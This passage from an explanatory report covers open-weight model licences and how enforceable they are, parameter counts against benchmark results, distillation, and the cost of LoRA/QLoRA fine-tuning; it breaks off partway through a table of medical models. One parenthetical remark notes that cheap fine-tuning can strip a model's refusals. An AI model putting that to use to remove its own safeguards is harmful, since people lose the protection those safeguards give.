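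Critics of the "open source" label still welcomed the release. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* quotes the research group EleutherAI, which accused Meta of spreading misinformation about the license but also called it the company's most permissive yet. In Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*, Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, calls Llama 2 a step toward "moving AI from the hands of the few to the many". The label also matters legally because the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for models under open-source licenses.

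In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition of open-source AI, separate from its older definition for software. It requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, and the release of the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mistral 7B meets the license requirement but not the data requirement, and Llama 2 meets neither. OSI's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that Llama 3 fails the software definition so plainly that there is no need to apply the new one.

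### What a license can enforce

A developer can enforce a license as a contract or through copyright. A contract binds only people who have agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone, including a person who got the file from a stranger. But it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. US copyright law protects the work of human authors, and a training program sets the value of each weight automatically. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data and the design. If that argument fails, someone who copies Llama 2 from a friend may have no legal obligation to Meta. The agreement counts any use of the model as acceptance, but a court might not hold people to terms they never saw. Trade secret law doesn't protect the developer either, because the file is public.

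The ban on training with outputs is even weaker. If one person publishes a collection of Llama 2's answers, another can train a model on it without ever having used Llama 2 or accepted its license.

Meta would also struggle to discover a breach. It can't see how people use a downloaded model, so it depends on them to publish their work or on others to report them. If it does discover a breach, it still has to find the person responsible. It can then order them to delete the model, but it can't check every disk. The license sends any dispute to a court in California, which may have little power over someone in another country.

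Meta offered the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, but in March 2023 someone shared the weights by torrent. Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice over a program for downloading the weights, but people kept sharing the files.

A military project in China shows how little a use policy can do once the weights are public. Pomfret and Pang, reporting for Reuters, described a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from two institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. The researchers had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. They reported that it beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the tool was in service. Reuters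 could not confirm its abilities. In another paper, two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president of AI research, also doubted that the project had achieved much, calling 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison is misleading because the researchers were fine-tuning an existing model, and Meta's own fine-tuning of Llama 2 began with fewer examples. Pineau may still be right that ChatBIT was weak, since the published evidence for its quality is thin.

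It's not clear which license applied. Pomfret and Pang name the model as Llama 2 13B but say it came out in February 2023, when the first LLaMA was released. A version of the same report in Pakistan Today mentions only "an earlier Llama 13B". The first LLaMA was for non-commercial research, so its terms differed from Llama 2's, though Meta considered the use unauthorized in any case. Reuters reported no legal action. If the researchers had used Mistral 7B, they would not have broken its license. A model with 13 billion parameters would also probably fall short of the US threshold of "tens of billions".

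### How the terms have changed since 2023

Since Llama 2, some licenses have become looser and others stricter. In the table, "outputs" means using a model's answers to train a different language model.

| Release | License | Who needs separate permission | Outputs | Banned purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Forbidden | Listed in a use policy |
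| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Allowed | None |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Allowed, with a naming rule | Listed in a use policy |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Meta's own | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Allowed, with a naming rule | Listed in a use policy |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | MIT with one added condition | Nobody | Allowed | None |
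| GLM 5.2, 2026 | MIT | Nobody | Allowed | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Moonshot AI's own | Hosting companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue | Allowed | None beyond the law |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Allowed | None |

Meta lifted its ban on training other models on Llama's answers when it released Llama 3.1. A developer who distributes a model trained this way must start its name with "Llama". The safety researcher could therefore run her experiment with Llama 3.1, as long as she renamed her improved Mistral model before sharing it. Products that contain a recent Llama model must prominently display "Built with Llama".

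Later Llama licenses keep the 700-million-user rule but change the month in which users are counted. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* uses the month before that model's release, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* does the same for Llama 4. A company that grew past the limit in early 2024 can keep using Llama 2 but needs Meta's permission to use the newer models.

Meta also added a restriction for the European Union. According to Meta, it applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 series. Companies and individuals based in the EU may not build with these models, but they may use products that contain them. A company based elsewhere may sell such products in Europe and have its European staff work on them. The Open Source Initiative complains that the newer licenses exclude everyone in the EU, which is broader than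 the rule Meta describes.

Meta then briefly gave up on open weights. *Life After Llama* describes how it released Muse Spark, its first new model in a year, only as a closed model. In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that its *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists under Apache 2.0. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison calls the new terms a step up from the "janky Llama licenses of old". Meta used 4-bit quantization and other methods to shrink the model to under 20 GB, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), so it fits on a single gaming card. The model's parameter count exceeds the 2023 US size threshold, yet Meta imposes no use policy on it. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta also promised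 to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

Moonshot AI has tightened its terms. It released Kimi K2 under the MIT license, which is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, with an added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. The license on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page keeps that condition and adds a stricter one for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before it uses Kimi K3 commercially. The limit counts all of the group's revenue, including income unrelated to AI. Unlike Meta's test, it has no fixed date, so a host that starts below the limit can later exceed it and need an agreement. The license exempts internal use, and a company that only builds the model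 into an app needs no agreement.

The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million limit "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of revenue in some of these agreements and that the Chinese company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. Moonshot can enforce this clause more easily than Meta can enforce its use policy, because a host advertises its service, has assets to lose and wants to stay in business.

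The clause affects ordinary users through the price hosts charge. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). That would fill the memory of 65 gaming cards with 24 GB each, so nearly everyone will have to use a host. A host that hands over 30% of its revenue must charge about 43% more to keep the same amount. Willison found seven companies offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. That may reflect their agreements with Moonshot or the cost of running such a large model.

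Other developers' terms vary by model. Mistral AI limited Mistral Large 2 to research and other non-commercial use in 2024, then released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in 2025, but according to besthub.dev it offers the newer Qwen 3.6-Plus only through its own service. The same site reports that the Chinese company MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of its M2.7 model, and that users disagree about whether this applies to a programmer who runs the model privately to write code. Google's 2024 Gemma models came with Google's own list of prohibited uses. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 under the MIT license, as Lawfare reports, and advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware.

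daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up* summarizes a May 2026 post arguing that terms were tightening across the industry. The post cited Meta's and Alibaba's closed models and new license conditions from Moonshot and Mistral AI. Muse Glimmer has since weakened the point about Meta, and GLM 5.2's MIT license is another counterexample. Kimi K3 strengthens the argument, but only for companies that sell access to models. For someone who runs a mid-sized model at home, the terms are better than in 2023, since Muse Glimmer comes with fewer conditions than Llama 2 70B. It is also far more capable and fits on one card.

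In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sees a different threat in the export controls that China proposed in October 2026. The controls cover 23 AI-related technologies, including language models, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but the government would have more say over the transfer of the models themselves. An account linked to Chinese state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't stopping such releases now but is making clear that it could. A ban would block future downloads from Chinese developers, whatever license they chose, but people abroad who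 already have the Kimi K3 files would keep them.

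## How well does parameter count predict what a model can do?

A model's parameter count determines how much memory it needs but is only a rough guide to what the model can do. When one developer trains several sizes in the same way, the larger ones are reliably better. This pattern does not hold reliably across developers and years, and a new model can outperform an older one many times its size.

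### Mistral 7B against Llama 2

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. A standard benchmark in 2023 was MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects such as law and medicine. Touvron and colleagues at Meta found that Llama 2 answered 45.3% correctly at 7 billion parameters, 54.8% at 13 billion, 62.6% at 34 billion and 68.9% at 70 billion. On average, each doubling in size added about 7 points.

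Models from other developers were far off this line. Falcon 40B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 55.4%, about the same as Llama 2 13B. Falcon 7B scored 26.2%, barely better than guessing. Google's PaLM scored 69.3% with 540 billion parameters, and Llama 2 70B nearly matched it with about an eighth as many.

Mistral 7B scored much higher than its parameter count would predict. Jiang and colleagues measured 60.1% on MMLU, against 55.6% for Llama 2 13B. In their table, Llama 2 13B did slightly better on one benchmark, although Mistral AI claimed that its model won on all of them. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Llama 2 13B scored 29.0% and Mistral 7B 28.8%.

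That table left out Llama 2 70B, but Mistral AI soon tested all the models again. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, reported these percentages:

| Benchmark | Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B | Equivalent Llama 2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 44.4 | 55.6 | 62.5 | 69.9 | 29 billion |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 56.6 | 64.0 | 62.5 | 73.0 | 11 billion |
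| Natural Questions | Questions typed into Google | 17.5 | 16.7 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 46 billion |
| GSM8K | School math word problems | 16.0 | 34.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 27 billion |
| MATH | Competition math problems | 3.9 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 55 billion |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 11.6 | 18.9 | 26.2 | 29.3 | 42 billion |
| MBPP | Basic Python exercises | 26.1 | 35.4 | 50.2 | 49.8 | Over 70 billion |

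Mistral 7B scored lower than Llama 2 70B on both tests of factual knowledge, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It scored nearly as high on competition math and slightly higher on basic Python exercises.

The last column builds on a measure from the first Mistral 7B paper, in which Jiang and colleagues estimated how large a Llama 2 model would have to be to match theirs. Their estimate was more than three times Mistral 7B's size for reasoning, reading comprehension and MMLU, but only 1.9 times for knowledge. The column applies the same idea to each benchmark, assuming that every doubling in size between two Llama 2 models adds the same number of points. We can check this assumption against Meta's unreleased 34-billion-parameter model. Interpolating between Meta's MMLU scores at 13 and 70 billion parameters gives 62.9%, and the model's actual score was 62.6%.

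The size of the Llama 2 model that would match Mistral 7B ranges from 11 billion to over 70 billion parameters, depending on the test, so "equivalent to a model three times its size" describes only some of Mistral 7B's abilities. The estimate for Natural Questions is the least reliable, because Llama 2 13B scored lower on that test than Llama 2 7B.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Mistral 7B scored 69.9% on TriviaQA in the first paper and 62.5% in the second, although Mistral AI ran both tests. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B scored 69.6% when Mistral AI took the most common of eight answers to each question, and 56.8% when Meta counted a single answer.

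The chat versions were even closer. On MT-Bench, in which another AI model grades conversations out of 10, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.84 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B scored 6.86. People who compared anonymous answers on a public website had a modest preference for Mistral 7B Instruct over Llama 2 13B's chat model, choosing it about 55% of the time.

### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into a model, takes account of how long the developer trained it as well as its size. A common approximation is:

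training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For the largest and smallest Llama 2 models this gives:

- Llama 2 70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP
- Llama 2 7B: 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

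Epoch AI similarly estimates that training Llama 2 70B took 8.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations, and Meta reported using 9.3 times as many GPU-hours to train it as to train Llama 2 7B.

Mistral AI has not disclosed how many tokens it used to train Mistral 7B, so nobody outside the company can calculate the model's training compute. Training it on 2 trillion tokens would have taken about 8.8 × 10²² FLOP. Matching Llama 2 70B's training compute would have taken about 19 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Meta used.

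A mixture-of-experts model's training compute depends only on the parameters it uses for each token. Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2, 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is consistent with training on about 16 trillion tokens using 32 billion parameters per token. Counting all one trillion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, on which OpenAI's June 2023 GPT-4 scores 121.8 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists some open-weight models from lowest to highest score.

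| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | June 2023 | 30 billion | 1.9 | 99.9 |
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | 2.4 | 103.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 13 billion | 1.6 | 105.3 |
| Qwen-7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | 1.0 | 106.5 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion | Undisclosed | 111.4 |
| Qwen-14B | September 2023 | 14 billion | 2.5 | 112.4 |
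| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 8.1 | 113.1 |
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 34 billion | 6.1 | 117.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 9 billion | 4.3 | 119.5 |

Most of these scores are uncertain by about 4 points either way, so the index can't show whether Mistral 7B or Llama 2 70B is more capable, although they fall on opposite sides of the 2023 US size threshold. Compute predicts the order somewhat better than parameter count does. The two models trained with the most compute are near the top, while Falcon 40B and MPT-30B, the second and fourth largest, are at the bottom.

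Training compute is also a poor predictor of capability when models come from different years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train gpt-oss-20b, which it released in August 2025. That is about a third less than Llama 2 70B took, yet gpt-oss-20b is far more capable.

### Why size and ability come apart

A model's capability also depends on how much text it was trained on. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, about 29 per parameter for the 70-billion-parameter model and 286 for the 7-billion one. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022 that a fixed training budget produces the most capable model at about 20 tokens per parameter. But that model may be large and expensive to run.

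Training a smaller model for longer takes extra compute up front but saves compute every time someone uses the model. Jiang and colleagues made this argument for Mistral 7B, saying that earlier research had related ability to training compute and neglected the compute used for inference. Touvron and colleagues saw no sign that any of the Llama 2 models had stopped improving after 2 trillion tokens, so there was room to train for longer still. Meta later trained Llama 3.1 8B with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, about 50% more than Llama 2 70B.

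The choice of training text matters as well as the amount. Code Llama 7B is Llama 2 7B with further training, mostly on computer code, and has the same number of parameters. In Mistral AI's tests, the extra training raised the HumanEval score from 11.6% to 31.1%, higher than Llama 2 70B's, but lowered the TriviaQA score from 63.8% to 34.9%.

Languages show a similar effect. Mistral AI greatly increased the share of non-English training text for Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2023. Mixtral beat Llama 2 70B by less than a point on MMLU in English, but by 6 to 7 points on the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions.

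Distillation is another way to get more from the same number of parameters. In the simplest form, a small "student" model learns from the written answers of a larger "teacher". A richer form uses the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. For example, if a training text says "The capital of Australia is Canberra", ordinary training teaches the student only that "Canberra" came after "is". A teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6% and "located" 2% (invented numbers). The student learns from all of these probabilities, so it also learns which wrong answers are plausible.

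Meta used several forms of distillation for its 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. According to Verdict, the first phase of training used the probabilities from Muse Spark, Meta's closed model. The second added longer texts and more detailed reasoning. The third included "on-policy" distillation, in which the student model generates answers and the teacher model evaluates them, so the training corrects mistakes the student actually makes.

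Distillation from a larger model can greatly improve a smaller one. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A version that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its much larger R1 model scored 62%. Distillation also makes compute figures misleading, because the smaller model's total leaves out the compute used to train the larger one.

Finally, a model can give better answers by doing more computation per question. Developers now train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, usually by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 32-billion-parameter model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning does about 18 times as much arithmetic as a 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 500 tokens. Generating 20,000 tokens can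 take several minutes on a gaming card.

Even with the 2023 models, extra computation could make up for smaller size. When Meta allowed one attempt at each HumanEval problem, Llama 2 70B solved 29.9% and Llama 2 7B solved 12.8%. With 100 attempts, the 7B model wrote at least one correct program for 45.6% of the problems. Extra attempts help only when someone can tell which one is right, which is possible for code with automatic tests but usually not for a legal memo.

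### What fits on one gaming card

These methods have made the models that people can run at home much more capable. The table pairs each small model with an earlier closed model at about the same level, using GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI collected in 2025, mostly from independent testers. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

| Model for one gaming card | Parameters | Date | Score | Earlier closed model | Months between |
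|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | September 2023 | 18% | None | |
| Phi 3 Medium | 14 billion | April 2024 | 33% | GPT-4, June 2023 (31%) | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 billion | September 2024 | 47% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (47%) | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | 33 billion | January 2025 | 62% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62%) | 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | 8 billion | May 2025 | 61% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62%) | 8 |
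| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | July 2025 | 74% | o1, December 2024 (75%) | 7 |

Mistral 7B did worse than guessing, probably because it often failed to give a usable answer. Less than two years later, a model of about the same size scored 61% on these questions, twice GPT-4's 2023 score. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, but Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters. If that is right, the newer model has about 1/220 as many parameters as GPT-4.

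Progress has continued in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave Muse Glimmer 35 points on its overall index. Google's Gemma 4 31B, about the same size and four months older, got 30. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026 with a trillion parameters, got 36. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Muse Glimmer also beat Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B on published benchmarks. Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, considers Qwen3.6 27B a fairer comparison than Alibaba's similarly sized mixture-of-experts model, because both it and Muse Glimmer use all their parameters for every token.

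Among models from the same developer, extra size now seems to improve scores less than it did for Llama 2, at least on this kind of test. On Epoch AI's capability index in February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9 and Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 146.1, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely. Flash has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token, while Plus has 397 billion and uses 17 billion. Flash could fit on one good gaming card at 4 bits per parameter, and it also scored level with Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025.

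Xiao, Cai and colleagues proposed a "densing law" for this trend in 2024. They defined a model's density as its equivalent size divided by its real size, much as Mistral AI did in 2023. The density of the best open-weight models, they found, doubled about every three months. At that rate, density would grow about a hundredfold in the 20 months between Mistral 7B and the 8-billion-parameter model in the table.

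The jump on GPQA Diamond is at least consistent with a gain that large, but density depends on the test. Relative to Llama 2, Mistral 7B's density is 4.0 on MMLU and only 1.6 on TriviaQA. Long reasoning helps on GPQA Diamond, and the newer model could do it while Mistral 7B could not, so density would probably grow much more slowly if it were measured on trivia questions.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

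The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates range from three months to about a year, largely because researchers compare different models on different tests.

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one gaming card lag the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. It drew one trend line through the scores of the best small models and another through those of the best models overall, then measured the average time between the lines. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on a harder version of MMLU and 6.3 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. These results partly overlap because the index includes the other two tests.

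The lag was 12.4 months on LM Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Developers can tune a small model for a known benchmark more easily than for whatever people ask, and Epoch AI gives such tuning as a reason to expect a longer lag in everyday use. However, the small models were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the leading models.

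Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag for open-weight models of any size. Between January and May 2026, the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models on its capability index. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model had outscored it by more than chance might explain.

Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, while GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025. By score alone, Kimi K2.5 was nearly six months behind. But its plausible range runs from 145 to 155, so Epoch AI's rule could treat the two models as equal and measure the lag from a later closed model. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for the whole period rose from four months to six.

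An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the lag may have grown a little. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from late 2026, is evidence against this, but it describes a single model.

A different method gives longer lags. For each benchmark, it sets a series of score levels, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model reached each level an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several levels in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later. When applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, the method gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The lag on both kinds was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

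The difference most likely arises because public questions end up in training data, or because developers tune their models to score higher on familiar tests. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from the testing itself, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores.

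The private figures are therefore a better guide to how a model will do on new problems, though they may be somewhat too high. All these estimates also leave out closed models that companies have built but not released. The lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, can differ from the overall lag.

### What small models still lack

Factual recall depends more on size than reasoning does, because a model has to store facts in its weights. Jiang and colleagues suggested that Mistral 7B's limited parameter count explained its weaker knowledge scores. Writing more tokens can help a model work out a sum but not recall a fact it never stored, such as the date of an obscure treaty.

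Mixtral 8x7B provides some support for the view that models with more parameters recall more facts. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, the same as Llama 2 13B, but has 47 billion in total. It scored 71.5% on TriviaQA, against 64.0% for Llama 2 13B and 62.5% for Mistral 7B. It fell short of Llama 2 70B's 73.0%, although it beat that model on math and code. Mixtral's training data was also different, so the extra parameters may not account for the whole gain. A user can compensate for poor recall by giving the model a search tool or the relevant documents, which works well for summarizing contracts but less well when the user doesn't know what to look up.

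Long tasks without supervision are harder because errors add up. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 98%. They would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, the first model finishes 37% of the time and the second 13%. Real models can notice and fix some of their mistakes, but a small difference in reliability still matters much more when nobody is checking the work.

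Even very large open-weight models have been further behind on such tasks than on exam questions. In November 2025, METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can complete, tested a version of Kimi K2. The model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person roughly an hour. It did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nearly nine months earlier. Kimi K2 reached an 80% success rate only on tasks as short as 15 minutes.

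Developers are now building small models for this kind of work. Hugging Face (2026) says Muse Glimmer is designed for agents that run on the user's own computer, where they might write code or analyze private documents. Meta tested it on multi-step research, tool use and software repair and, according to Verdict, calls the results strong for its size class. Raschka notes that Muse Glimmer is limited to about 131,000 tokens at once, half as many as Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. An agent can use these up quickly as it reads files and records its progress.

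Limited memory makes this worse on a home computer, because a long task needs a large cache. Epoch AI cautiously estimates that raising the allowance from 8,000 to 20,000 tokens would cut the largest model that fits on a 24 GB card from about 27 billion parameters to 11 billion. A programmer can avoid most of these problems by giving such a model short jobs and checking each result, but has to stay at the keyboard.

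## How do people who could not train such a model adapt one, and what have they built?

Few organizations could afford to train Llama 2 70B, but a university, a company or even a single programmer can adapt it, because they start from the finished weights and pay only for the extra training.

### The cost of training and the cost of adapting

Touvron and colleagues report that training Llama 2 70B took 1.72 million A100 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost $3.4 million, excluding staff, data and failed attempts.

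Two later projects show how much less an adaptation can cost. *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team led by EPFL, a Swiss technical university, trained Llama 2 70B further on medical text. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) turned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA into a chatbot called Guanaco.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
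|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 2 70B | 1,720,320 | $3.4 million |
| Training Llama 2 7B | 184,320 | $369,000 |
| Further training of Llama 2 70B to make Meditron-70B | 42,496 | $85,000 |
| Fine-tuning LLaMA 65B to make Guanaco | 24 | $48 |

The computing needed rises with the amount of training text. Meditron-70B was trained on 48 billion tokens, about 2.4% of the 2 trillion that Meta used, and the run took 2.5% as many chip-hours. Guanaco needed only a small set of examples, mainly to teach the model how to respond, because Meta's training had already given it its language and general knowledge.

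Memory is harder to save. Ordinary fine-tuning calculates a gradient for every weight, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight changed. The usual training method, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight. The weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each and the averages take 4 bytes each, for a total of 12 bytes per weight. Llama 2 70B therefore needs 840 GB, more than a server with eight 80 GB cards can hold. Even Mistral 7B needs 88 GB, too much for one of those cards.

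### LoRA

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which avoids most of this difficulty by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small correction to them.

Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. One of the matrices in each layer of Llama 2 70B turns a list of 8,192 numbers into another list of the same length. It has 8,192 × 8,192 weights, about 67 million, and ordinary fine-tuning can change each one independently.

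LoRA assumes that the useful changes to a weight matrix follow a simple pattern. A 10-by-10 multiplication table is an extreme example, because the ten numbers along the top and the ten down the side determine all 100 entries. A matrix made this way from one row and one column has rank 1. Adding 16 such matrices gives a matrix of rank at most 16, which can hold a more complicated pattern.

If W is the original matrix and x is the list of numbers going into it, LoRA calculates:

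output = Wx + BAx

B and A are two thin matrices whose product is the correction. With rank 16, the procedure is as follows:

1. The program freezes W.
2. It creates A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns of random numbers, and B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns of zeros. Their product is zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.
3. For each training example, A reduces the 8,192 input numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 8,192. The program adds the result to W's usual output.
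4. The program compares the model's prediction with the right answer and adjusts only A and B.
5. After training, the user can multiply B by A and add the product to W. The adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

A and B have 131,072 numbers each, or about 262,000 together, which is 0.4% of the 67 million in W. Only the numbers in A and B need gradients and running averages.

Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 GB. When they adapted only two matrices per layer at rank 4, the file they had to save shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. At that size, the model and 100 different corrections take up 354 GB, while 100 fully fine-tuned copies would take up 35 terabytes.

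LoRA can also match the quality of ordinary fine-tuning. On eight language tests, the small model RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million numbers, and 86.4 with ordinary fine-tuning, which trained 125 million. For some tasks on GPT-3, a rank of 1 or 2 was enough. Harder tasks may need a higher rank, which reduces the savings.

### QLoRA

LoRA still has to keep the frozen weights in memory. For Llama 2 70B at 16 bits, they take 140 GB.

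QLoRA, the method Dettmers and colleagues used for Guanaco, stores the frozen weights at 4 bits and converts each matrix to 16 bits before using it in a calculation. The small LoRA matrices stay at 16 bits throughout. Earlier quantization methods worked for inference but failed during training.

QLoRA also rounds weights to values that suit them better than the evenly spaced ones in ordinary 4-bit files. Most weights lie close to zero, so QLoRA places more of its 16 values there. It then quantizes the scaling constants. One 32-bit constant for every 64 weights adds 0.5 bits per weight, and QLoRA reduces this to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. If the graphics card briefly runs out of memory, QLoRA moves some of the optimizer's running averages to the computer's ordinary memory.

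At 4.127 bits each, 65 billion weights take 33.5 GB. With the LoRA matrices and working data, fine-tuning needs less than 48 GB, so it fits on a single professional graphics card. Ordinary fine-tuning needs more than 780 GB. QLoRA matched 16-bit fine-tuning in the tests, but only when the researchers added LoRA matrices to every large matrix in the model, which took many more LoRA matrices than Hu and colleagues had used.

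Newer models need similar amounts of memory. *FinLoRA* (2024), which adapts Meta's Llama 3 to finance, reports 8.3 GB for the 8-billion-parameter version at 4 bits and 42.8 GB for the 70-billion-parameter version. A 12 GB gaming card can therefore fine-tune a model of about Mistral 7B's size, but a model as large as Llama 2 70B needs a professional card or several gaming cards.

Guanaco's quality is uncertain. Dettmers and colleagues report that it reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on a set of test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, but they also warn that such chatbot benchmarks are not trustworthy. In their head-to-head ratings, GPT-4 was 326 points ahead of Guanaco, which corresponds to winning about 87% of the time, though GPT-4 was judging its own answers.

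Their finding about data is more useful to someone with little money. A chatbot trained on 9,000 good examples beat one trained on 450,000 examples from a collection less suited to conversation. A small team can check 9,000 examples by hand. (It can also use the same cheap methods to remove a model's refusals, and ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens them by accident.)

### Medical models

Meditron-70B was an attempt to give the public a medical model close to the best closed ones. Its training text included 5 million medical papers, 16 million abstracts and about 46,000 clinical guidelines, from sources such as the World Health Organization and the Red Cross. The researchers mixed in 1% general text to keep the model from losing what it had learned earlier. Training took two weeks on 128 of the university's own A100 chips.

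They then fine-tuned the model on practice questions for each medical test and did the same with the original Llama 2 70B. Each average in the table covers five scores, two of which come from the same US licensing questions, once with four answer options and once with five.

| Model | Made from | Extra training | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | General instructions | 37.5 |
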